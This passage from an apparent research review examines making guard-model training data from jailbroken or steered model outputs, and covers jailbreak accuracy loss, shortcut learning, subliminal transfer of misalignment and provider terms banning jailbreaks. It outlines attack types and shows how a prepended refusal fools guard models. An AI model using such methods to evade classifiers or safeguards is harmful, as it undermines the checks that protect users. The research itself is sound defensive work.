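A larger λ pushes the output harder towards the chosen concept. The team found *v* using 128 pairs of examples, with one example in each pair showing the concept and the other not. The simplest of their four methods takes the average activations for the examples that show the concept and subtracts the average for those that don't. Another rescales that vector to a standard length, and the remaining two derive *v* from a predictor trained on the activations.

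The four concepts were toxicity, hallucination (stating falsehoods), sycophancy, and unfaithfulness (here, giving an answer that a supplied document doesn't support). The source models were the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2. Combining these with ten steering strengths gave 320 small datasets.

Stronger steering usually produced more of the concept but less coherent text. It also reduced diversity across a dataset, measured by compression, in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept. The exception was sycophancy in the smaller model. Variety of vocabulary within single answers fell much less, so someone reading one answer at a time could easily miss how alike the answers were. The smaller model gave the better balance of success, coherence and diversity in eight of 16 comparisons, and the larger model did in two. The other six were inconclusive.

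To train classifiers on the smaller model's outputs, the team then took an existing dataset for each concept, replaced every violating example with a steered one, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the result. For comparison, they trained one classifier on the original data and another on answers from adversarial prompting, in which a carefully refined instruction asks the model for violating text. The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random violating example above a random acceptable one (0.5 for guessing).

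| Concept | Original data | Adversarial prompting | Best steered data | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

Steered data made the better classifier on three of the four concepts, though the difference for hallucination is tiny. Steered data never matched the original data. In these runs, the team steered every layer of the model. In 24 further runs on unfaithfulness, the team steered one layer at a time and reports that 12 beat prompting, which brings the total to 41 of 136. The detailed results show 11, for a total of 40, but by either count most settings were worse than simply asking for the text.

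Choosing the settings that produce the most of the concept is a poor strategy. Across 28 runs per concept, steering success correlated negatively with the classifier's score for every concept, from −0.41 to −0.79. Coherence predicted the score well for three concepts, but its correlation with the score was −0.69 for sycophancy.

The most consistent guide was the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

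3 / (1/success + 1/coherence + 1/diversity).

A low value on any of the three terms lowers the score. With n-gram diversity as the third term, the correlation was positive for all four concepts, but only between 0.27 and 0.43. The correlation was about 0.64 in the single-layer runs.

This is moderate evidence that diversity matters. The team never varied diversity while holding the other two qualities fixed, so part of the correlation may have another cause. None of the concepts involves dangerous instructions, and steering failed on toxicity, the concept closest to ordinary content moderation. The experiment also replaced real examples, which few developers would do. When the team instead added steered text to the original data, good and bad settings gave nearly the same score. For a developer who already has plenty of real examples, the quality of synthetic ones may not matter much, but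 adding them may not help much either.

### Guard models on new prompts

A classifier can do well on familiar prompts and still fail in use. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell 57.2 points to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell only 6.5 points.

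The two sets differ in make-up, which distorts the comparison. Going by the paper's totals, about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. (The paper's list of sources adds up to 100 more harmless prompts than its total.) A guard model that lets nearly everything through would score far better on the public set. The totals also make it possible to estimate what share of the harmful prompts each model caught:

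| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

By these estimates, LlamaGuard's 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts, because it missed most of the harmful ones in both sets. Qwen3Guard's drop reflects a real decline in performance. Granite's small drop doesn't show that it is robust, because it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly blocked about a third of the harmless ones. In 11.1% of cases, Granite replied to the prompt instead of giving a safety label.

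Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have trained on some of the public prompts, but the experiment can't prove it because training on a narrow style of prompt would produce the same pattern without memorisation. The public requests tend to be openly harmful, while many of the new ones are worded as corporate or research enquiries. Across all the guard models, 96.8% of judgements on business-style prompts were wrong.

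The new set may also be unfairly hard. Its prompts were written in styles expected to succeed, and one printed example is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would have legitimate reasons to ask. The annotators' close agreement on the labels shows only that they applied the same standard, and a guard model's policy may reasonably be more permissive. The margin of error on 145 prompts is about eight points, so chance could account for Granite's entire drop but is a poor explanation for Qwen3Guard's.

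Narrow style and debatable labels probably explain much of Qwen3Guard's result, and memorisation may also contribute. A fairer test would include new prompts as blunt as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught those, memorisation would look unlikely. Until then, a team that takes its seed requests from public datasets and disguises them all with one attack should expect its classifier to have similar blind spots.

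### Real conversations and several source models

Mining attack tactics from chat logs, as *WildTeaming at Scale* does, adds styles that researchers wouldn't have invented. The best evidence for using real logs is still Rao and colleagues' finding that F1 dropped without them.

Broader data also helped in a much smaller project. The first detector in *GuardNet* (2026) did well on data like its training data but had an F1 of only 0.46 on an unfamiliar dataset. Its developers added examples with other languages, other attack techniques and subtler wording. Stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, raised the score by only 0.048 when the data stayed the same.

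But more variety in the training data doesn't always help. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) describes guard models trained on extra datasets and tested on a kind of failure that none of those datasets contained. The extra data reliably improved detection of some failures, such as scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims, but for others it made little difference or reduced detection. General variety may not fill a known gap, so a team that has one should collect examples of the particular harm or attack that is missing.

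Using several source models is another way to add variety. Schaffelder and Gatt started with about 15,000 questions that people had answered, and replaced the answers with text from either one Llama model or four models from different developers. They did this with small, medium and large source models, then fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on the results. Models trained on several sources predicted human writing better than models trained on one, and their output was more varied.

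The effect on safety depended on the size of the source models. Schaffelder and Gatt gave the trained models harmful questions combined with known jailbreaks, and counted the answers that an automated judge rated both harmful and well written. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the version trained on a single small source gave 36.3% of those answers, compared with the 25% expected from an equal split among the four versions tested. For the 70-billion-parameter model, mixing sources was riskier when the sources were larger. They suggest that several large models may give conflicting signals about what to refuse.

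The training data consisted entirely of ordinary questions and answers, and the source models also differed in style and safety training, so the study provides little direct evidence about jailbroken text. It does suggest that an assistant trained on mixed sources needs a new safety test. Conflicting refusal patterns should matter less for guard models, which learn only to predict labels. *SingGuard-NSFA* describes using 74 open models to write training examples.

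Adding source models won't correct the corpus's uneven coverage of subjects if all the models have strong safeguards on the same ones. A team short of text on biology needs at least one model with weaker safeguards on that subject, or another method, such as the templates that Górski and colleagues used for text on self-harm.

### Harmless examples and other languages

Coverage also matters for the harmless half of the corpus, as the needless refusals in the WildJailbreak experiments showed. Jailbroken data creates another problem if a team saves the refusals as examples of safe answers. In the fraud and weapons example, the attack produces 800 harmful and 200 safe answers about fraud, but 80 harmful and 920 safe answers about weapons. A classifier trained on these answers could learn that text about weapons is usually safe.

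Including equal numbers of harmful and safe answers within each category would remove that clue. Contrastive benign prompts go further by also matching the wording of harmful prompts. In *SingGuard-NSFA*'s pipeline, each source model writes a risky example together with a harmless one on the same subject and in the same style. A later version of *GuardNet* added harmless instructions structured like attacks.

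The data in each language should also be checked category by category. Onuoha and colleagues examined safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French, and found no native-language examples of self-harm or sexual content in either African language. Saying that a dataset covers a dozen languages can hide such gaps, because the data for one language may be only a few hundred machine-translated prompts that one person checked.

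Machine translation is the cheapest way to add missing languages, but its quality varies. In one project that used the same process for Hausa and Swahili, the Swahili text met the quality threshold but part of the Hausa text did not. Translation also keeps the subjects of the English original, so it can't add local slurs or scams that the original lacks.

Some evidence suggests that scarce data leaves models vulnerable. Onuoha and colleagues cite 2026 tests by Marx and Dunaiski in which translating a harmful request into a less common language largely no longer worked, but attacks spread over a conversation still produced harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time. The audit found that data for such conversations is especially scarce. The scarcity may explain why these attacks still work, but this is unproven because nobody filled the gap and measured the result.

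### Keeping up with new attacks

Coverage declines as attackers change their methods. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

Retraining the detector every week largely solved the problem, even without new human labels. The detector labelled each week's prompts itself, and the researchers added them to the training data as if the labels were correct. With the false alarm rate held at 0.1%, this cut the share of missed attacks from 4% to 0.3%, about as good as having people label every prompt.

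Self-labelling works only while attacks change gradually. The detector will label a completely new kind of attack as harmless, and retraining then reinforces the mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it, combines the jailbreak with other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a chatbot answers them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this system missed 4.1% of attacks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it found some computer-generated attacks that the detector had missed.

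The dataset contains only reusable, single-message jailbreaks from 2023, and the attackers weren't trying to evade this detector, so weekly retraining may work less well today. The second system is still a useful example of how to renew a corpus, because each confirmed attack produces new harmful answers. Those answers add a new attack style but no new subjects, since the team must supply the harmful requests.

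## What the data inherits from the jailbroken model

Even a corpus that covers every subject carries traces of the model that wrote it and of the attack that jailbroke that model. A careful reader can spot some of these traces, such as factual errors or a theatrical tone, but others may not be visible in the text.

### The jailbreak tax

Only an expert can judge whether a jailbroken model's weapon instructions would work, and outsiders rarely have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, jailbreaking those models, and counting the correct answers.

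"The Jailbreak Tax" tested jailbroken models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, 1,000 school maths problems, and competition maths at several levels of difficulty. The researchers made Llama 3.1 models refuse a subject by giving them a standing instruction or fine-tuning them on refusals. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so they relied on its existing refusal training and had GPT-4o reword maths problems to sound dangerous, for example by changing apples to bombs. A third version of the problems, about unicorns and magic potions, was the baseline, so that odd wording alone couldn't explain a drop in accuracy.

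They then tried eight attacks. Two undid the restriction directly, with a contrary instruction or more fine-tuning. The others included filling the prompt with examples of compliance, translating the request, and having another model rewrite it repeatedly.

If *B* is the unrestricted model's accuracy and *J* is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers, the jailbreak tax is

(*B* − *J*) / *B*.

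Suppose a model normally gets 90% of questions right. Under a jailbreak it answers 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 360 right, so *J* is 72% and the tax is (90 − 72)/90 = 20%. The 500 refusals don't count, because the tax measures the quality of the answers a researcher would collect.

The jailbreak tax, the share of accuracy lost to a jailbreak, reached 92% in the maths tests. The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally solved 93.9% of the school problems, but PAIR, one of the rewriting attacks, reduced that accuracy by up to 91%, leaving about 8% of its answers correct. The contrary instruction didn't lower accuracy, and fine-tuning and examples of compliance lowered it only a little. The loss therefore comes from the attack and isn't a lasting effect of refusal training.

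An attack's success rate did not clearly indicate its tax. Examples of compliance worked on fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions but largely preserved accuracy. Two rewriting attacks got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, while the tax on that model reached 26%. Chae and colleagues' results for Mistral roughly followed the success rate, but a team that needs accurate answers can't choose an attack by success rate alone.

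### Stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was about as high for the 405-billion-parameter Llama as for the smaller ones. But an Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the tax is lower for more capable models. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless science questions. The average tax fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning.

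The choice of attacks may explain much of the disagreement. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 disguise the request with a cipher, and a stronger model is better at decoding it. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. The attack that reduced Llama's performance the most had another model rewrite the request, and a stronger model can't recover a detail that the rewriting removed. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some of their tests Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question itself.

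Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need recall. Across all the Claude models, the average loss was 21.8% on the set that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test on a multi-step agent task, several jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. A corpus of harmful agent behaviour may therefore contain more mistakes than a corpus of chat answers. Longer attack prompts also tended to reduce accuracy more, so a team with two working attacks should probably try the shorter one first.

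These figures are somewhat optimistic for data collection. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result for each jailbreak. A team using one fixed format would probably lose more. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against the filters Anthropic now uses.

Still, jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning scored higher on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without an attack. This strengthens the case for jailbreaking a closed model for its superior knowledge. That case looked weak when Claude Opus 4 lost up to 56% of its accuracy.

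### Whether wrong answers matter

A team can estimate how much a jailbreak reduces the accuracy of its own data by sending a few hundred questions with known answers through the same attack. Using a language model as a judge, the usual method, is a poor substitute for this test. Yan (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, found that such judges tend to rely on toxic wording, and that attack success doesn't match how much dangerous knowledge a model has. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter judge that splits an answer into ordered steps and checks them against outside sources. This judge reclassified many apparent successes as invalid.

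The accuracy of the training examples may not matter much for a guard model. A harmful recipe with the wrong temperature has the same subject, vocabulary and layout as a correct one, and a service would want to block both. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the source model always names the same wrong ingredient, the guard model might come to rely on that name and rate a correct recipe as less harmful. Keeping only verified answers would prevent this, but would leave the team with a file of harmful instructions that work.

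In preference training, the quality of the rejected answer seems to matter less than the quality of the preferred one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, kept the preferred answers fixed and varied the rejected ones, which barely changed the results. Improving the preferred answers consistently helped. They also show that the ideal result of DPO gives an answer *y* a probability proportional to

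π₀(*y*) · (*w*(*y*) / *l*(*y*))^(1/β),

where π₀ is the original model's probability, *w* and *l* are the answer's probabilities among preferred and rejected answers, and β controls how far the model may move from the original.

If every preferred answer is a refusal, *w* is close to zero for both a working recipe and a faulty one, so the ratio is small for both as long as the rejected answers include similar text. Pan and colleagues' argument isn't specifically about harmful text, and it doesn't justify using broken text, which may have caused Mistral's poor result with Emulated Disalignment. Fluent but wrong answers could be enough to teach a model to refuse. They are also safer to store, though someone who followed a faulty chemical recipe could still get hurt.

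### How style becomes a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that matches the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes text harmful. If most of the harmful examples came from one attack that made the model write in a theatrical voice, a classifier could score well by recognising the voice, then miss the same instructions in plain prose.

Refusal wording is a well-measured case. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines the 21,286 answers to harmful requests in WildGuardMix. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled harmless. Rao and colleagues had added complicated mixtures of refusal and compliance to the dataset, but it still has no example labeled as both a refusal and harmful.

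To test whether guard models had learned this pattern, Feng and colleagues added each of three short refusals to the start of 282 harmful answers. For 37.7% of the answers, at least one refusal changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless. Unrelated or neutral sentences did so for only 0.7%.

Two guard models trained on the Aegis2 dataset, or on data derived from it, made this mistake on 5.6% and 4.9% of the answers, not much more often than on neutral sentences. Aegis2's developers added 5,200 safe answers that explain a danger, offer other help or redirect the conversation, as well as plain refusals. That variety probably helped, although the guard models differ in other ways too.

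Feng and colleagues also reduced the problem without retraining. They suppressed a few internal components in seven guard models, and the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%.

A jailbroken source model may apologise or give a warning and then comply anyway. Teams should keep some of these answers in the training data, with the warnings intact, because they can teach a guard model that harmful text may follow an apology.

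Training data for protecting AI agents has similar faults. According to *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), attack examples in these datasets often contain the same phrases and appear at the end of the input. Models trained on these datasets miss attacks that lack the phrases and refuse harmless text that contains them.

Preference training can reward style as well. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six small models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to 10,000 safety prompts. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, but the model remained easy to jailbreak. The safest models were trained on pairs in which the model wrote both answers and a separate scoring model chose the better one.

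A simple classifier could easily distinguish GPT-4o's answers from the rejected ones, so the trained models had probably learned to prefer GPT-4o's style. This supports Chae and colleagues' practice of taking both answers from one model. That practice doesn't fully remove the problem, because an attack can give the rejected answers a distinct style.

Pairing machine-written harmful text with human-written harmless text is risky for the same reason. In Schaffelder and Gatt's data, the models' answers were about three times as long as people's and much more predictable. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The small Llama model had a median perplexity of 1.3 on its own answers and 7.0 on human ones. A classifier trained on such a corpus could learn to detect machine writing instead of harm.

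### A test that exposes shortcuts

An ordinary test set hides shortcuts because it comes from the same sources as the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this matters for classifiers that screen prompts by reading a language model's internal activations. The data came from 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total.

On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 with a standard test. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out each dataset in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one left out. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

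Another classifier correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier that recognises one of these datasets can label its prompts correctly. But this can't explain the whole gap, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points across five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

Fomin also looked for the features responsible. Let *w* be a feature's weight in the full classifier and *w*₋ᵢ its weight when dataset *i* is missing. Its retention is the lowest value of

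*w*₋ᵢ / *w*

over all the datasets. If a weight falls from 2.0 to 0.1 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.05, and the feature was mostly useful for that dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features turned out to be shortcuts of this kind. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight, didn't close the gap.

A team with jailbroken answers could run the same test with attacks in place of datasets:

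1. Collect answers under several attacks, and set aside some seed requests for testing.
2. Train on the answers from all the attacks but one. Then compare how many harmful answers the classifier catches from the familiar attacks and from the missing one, using only the requests set aside.
3. Send harmless requests through each attack, and count how many of the answers the classifier flags.

The last step matters because attacks differ in more than style. One attack may produce vaguer answers than another, and those would be harder to recognise whatever their style. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful answers from the attacks in its training data and 60% from the attack left out, but also flags 40% of bread recipes written in the style of the familiar attacks. It has clearly learned the style, and adding other harmless answers in that style to the training data should help.

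### The source model's view of the world

When a jailbroken model generates harmful requests, its output depends on what it learned to classify as harmful. Some of the requests may be harmless, as with the story about digital avatars from HarmAug's source model, but missing types of harm are harder to notice. A model trained mostly on American text might write many scams about American tax refunds and none about the payment systems used in Kenya.

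Most of the available evidence on stereotypes comes from ordinary model outputs. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) gave language models survey questions about these groups, and the models' answers mirrored those of human participants. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) cites earlier work in which models described Arab characters as "poor and struggling". It suggests that safety training probably hides these biases rather than removing them. If so, jailbreaking a model could expose them.

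The same paper cites a 2023 finding that including the word "Muslim" in a prompt made ChatGPT refuse more often. If an attack also succeeds less often when a request names a particular group, the corpus will contain fewer harmful examples about that group. A guard model trained on it could then be worst at recognising abuse of the groups the source model's developers tried hardest to protect.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) examines outputs that are closer to jailbroken data. Members of stereotyped groups attacked language models and marked the behaviour they found harmful or safe. In 81 responses, they found 139 instances of harmful behaviour and 41 of safe behaviour. Because the participants were trying to make the models produce stereotypes, these figures are weak evidence of how often stereotypes would appear in a corpus about fraud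 or weapons.

There is especially little evidence on whom jailbroken models portray as victims and offenders, so a team would have to check its own data. It could leave nationality, religion and sex out of the seed requests, then count which ones the source model supplies for each role in a sample of crime stories. If one nationality appears in 300 harmful answers and only 20 harmless ones, a classifier could learn to associate it with harm and block innocent questions from or about people of that nationality. Adding harmless examples that mention the same groups would weaken the association.

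Another check is to change one detail of a request and repeat the same attack. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) uses this approach to test whether chatbots treat otherwise identical requests about violence differently depending on the relationship between the people involved. A team could also swap nationalities or religions, then compare the success rates and the answers. It would need about 400 attempts per version to reliably detect a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%.

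### Subliminal learning

Some traits can pass from one model to another through text that appears unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues first described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025.

In the basic experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the outputs made up entirely of numbers and fine-tune a student model on them. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues also passed on misalignment through numbers, code and written reasoning, but found no transfer between models with different starting parameters.

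A little algebra shows why a shared starting point helps. Let θ be the starting parameters of both models, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For an input *x*, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how much the output changes with each parameter. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its parameters in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's original change is

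Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖²,

which can't be negative. A small training step therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the input is only a list of numbers. A student with different starting parameters has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that traits can pass between models without a shared starting point, but much more weakly than with one. They fine-tuned small base models, most with 160 million parameters, on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

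| Relationship between teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

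The last column leaves out the students that failed to beat every control, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. In their tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the parameters of a much smaller model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

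Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on the model's standing instruction. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when given the same instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% without it. A safety test that uses a different instruction could easily miss an inherited trait.

### Whether hidden traits reach safety data

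No published experiment appears to have tested subliminal learning with a jailbroken model's outputs or with a guard model. The nearest case is in *Mechanist* (2026), where an unsafe teacher answered questions about laboratory work and a filter kept only the safe answers. A student trained on those answers responded unsafely to 48.6% of laboratory questions that combined text and images, compared with 20.3% for the untrained model and 18.3% for a student that learned from a normal teacher.

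That is a large difference, but the training and test questions were both about laboratories. The unsafe teacher may have left out precautions in ways the filter didn't detect, in which case the student learned from the visible content of the text.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained student models on harmless prompts, using a misaligned teacher that had started from the same model. Misalignment passed to the students through ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, and more strongly when the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored each token. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe behaviour in agents also transferred despite safety measures applied to the training data.

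A judge can pass on traits too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student picked up a judge's traits from its scores alone, but no transfer was detectable when the judge came from a different model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same limit for a skill. After a teacher was trained to count letters, another copy of the same model got better at counting them by training on the teacher's unrelated answers. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

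The risk is probably low for guard models. They often come from a different family than the source model, as in HarmAug, and they learn to predict a label rather than reproduce the text.

The risk is greater when an assistant learns to imitate answers from a jailbroken copy of itself, even if those answers are harmless. A team might create such data by leaving the jailbreak on while it collects ordinary answers to balance the corpus. Collecting those answers from the model without the jailbreak would be safer.

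Reading the data or filtering out certain words can't rule out a hidden trait. A better check is to train one copy of the assistant on harmless answers collected under the jailbreak and another on answers to the same requests collected without it. The team can then compare the two copies on unrelated questions, with the same system prompt used in training.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to search for a trait nobody has thought to test for. The method compares the changes that several datasets from one teacher make to a student's parameters. Averaging these changes should mostly cancel the parts specific to each dataset and leave any trait present in everything the teacher wrote. This works only if the trait is more consistent across the datasets than any ordinary skill they teach. A jailbroken teacher may not meet that condition if the attack changes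 its behaviour only on some subjects.

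## Terms of service, licences and ownership

A team may have no right to use its corpus, even after checking it for gaps, errors and inherited traits. People often confuse four separate questions: whether the team may jailbreak the model, whether it may train on the outputs, who owns the outputs, and what licence a dataset of them can carry.

A researcher with an OpenAI business account who uses a jailbreak to get a fraudulent bank email breaks the company's rule against bypassing safeguards, but training a private classifier on that email may still fall within an exception. As between the researcher and OpenAI, the researcher owns the email, though possibly nobody holds copyright in it. A developer that generates harmful text with its own helpful-only model avoids most of these problems.

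### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers everyone who sends text to its Claude models, forbids jailbreaking without the company's prior authorisation. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. The policy's exception for security research applies to the rules on breaking into computers and networks, not to the rule on jailbreaks. Anthropic also bans many kinds of content outright, so asking for a phishing email can break the policy even if the model answers without a jailbreak.

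OpenAI's business agreement, published in May 2025, forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and its *Terms of Use* (2026), for individual users, contains nearly the same words. Google's general terms of May 2024 classify jailbreaking and adversarial prompting as abuse, except within Google's own safety and bug-testing programmes.

The companies' terms differ more on training. OpenAI forbids using outputs to develop models that compete with its products. Google's general terms forbid using AI-generated content from its services to develop any machine-learning model, while its separate terms for developers who use Gemini forbid developing competing models.

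Anthropic's position is less clear because three of its documents are not fully consistent. The *Commercial Terms of Service*, in force since June 2025, prohibit business customers from training competing AI models without approval. But those terms incorporate the Usage Policy, which requires prior authorisation for training any AI model on outputs, competing or not. The help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* says that customers may train models that don't compete, but a few lines earlier it says that they need written permission to train models. Asking for permission is safer, even for a model that doesn't compete, because the Usage Policy is part of the contract.

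Individual subscriptions are poorly suited to bulk collection. OpenAI forbids individual users from extracting outputs automatically. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit data harvesting and, in most cases, automated access without an API key, the credential that lets a program use the model.

### Open-weight licences

A company cannot cut off a researcher's access to a model they have already downloaded, but the model's licence may still restrict how they use it.

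Meta's Llama 3 licence of April 2024 barred people from using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. Three months later, the Llama 3.1 licence dropped this ban but required anyone who trains a model on Llama outputs and distributes it to start the model's name with "Llama". Since Llama 3.2, Meta's acceptable use policy has also forbidden users to circumvent safety measures, which covers jailbreaking.

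Under its 2024 terms for the first Gemma models, Google claims no rights in the models' outputs. But if a developer trains another model on those outputs so that it performs similarly to Gemma, the new model counts as a derivative, and the developer must pass Google's use restrictions on to the new model's users, including a ban on circumventing safety filters.

Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence with no conditions on jailbreaks or outputs. Qwen2.5-72B, whose base version the Qwen Team used to write unsafe answers, has a different licence. Under that licence, outsiders who train on the model's outputs and distribute the result must credit Qwen in the documentation.

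| Terms and date | May users bypass safeguards? | May they train non-competing models on outputs? | May they train competing models? | Exception for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, businesses (June 2025, with Usage Policy of November 2026) | Only with authorisation | Only with authorisation under the policy, though the help article allows it | Only with approval | Case by case |
| Anthropic, individuals (October 2025) | Only with authorisation | Only with authorisation under the policy | No | Case by case |
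| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | No | Yes | No, except private classifiers and OpenAI's own fine-tuning service | None in the agreement |
| OpenAI, individuals (January 2026) | No | Yes, but without automated collection | No | None in the terms |
| Google, general terms (May 2024) | No | No | No | Google's own testing programmes |
| Llama 3.2 (September 2024) | No | Yes, with "Llama" in the name if distributed | Same rule | None |
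| Gemma 1 (2024) | No | Yes | Yes, but the model may count as a derivative | None |
| Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | No rule | Yes, with a credit if distributed | Same rule | Not needed |
| Qwen3 (April 2025) | No rule | Yes | Yes | Not needed |

Companies revise these terms often. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's business terms are now dated 1 January 2026 and contain the same ownership clause. A team that wants to rely on the exception for private classifiers should check the current wording.

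### Does a safety model compete?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines "compete" in its terms, so the answer for a guard model depends on the examples they give.

Anthropic's help article lists content categorisation systems among the permitted uses, and a guard model is one. OpenAI's exception covers models meant mainly to classify data, provided the customer doesn't distribute or sell them, so it helps a company that wants a filter for its own chatbot but not an academic who wants to publish one. The academic could still argue that the guard model doesn't compete with anything OpenAI sells, but OpenAI offers a moderation classifier, which Chu and colleagues used to check their data. A general guard model in English is probably too similar to that classifier for the argument to work, though a Polish self-harm detector might be different enough.

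Anthropic's terms more clearly prohibit using its outputs to train an assistant to refuse. They bar training general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation, and an assistant trained to refuse is still a chatbot. They make no exception for a model that doesn't compete with anyone in the ordinary sense, such as a seven-billion-parameter model that never leaves a university.

How the team uses the jailbroken answer may also matter. Anthropic's list also prohibits "Using Outputs as training targets for models". In preference training, the jailbroken answer is the rejected one, so a researcher could argue that it isn't a target. I doubt that argument would succeed under the Usage Policy, which covers training on outputs in general. Refusal training that discards the harmful answer is easier to defend. If the researcher wrote the attack prompt and the model being trained generated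 its own refusal, none of the source model's text enters the training data, and the main problem is the jailbreak itself.

Labels generated by a model are also outputs. Mo and colleagues labelled their conversations with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that trained a commercial guard model on such labels would have to deal with all three providers' terms, even if every harmful answer came from an open model.

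### Who owns a jailbroken answer

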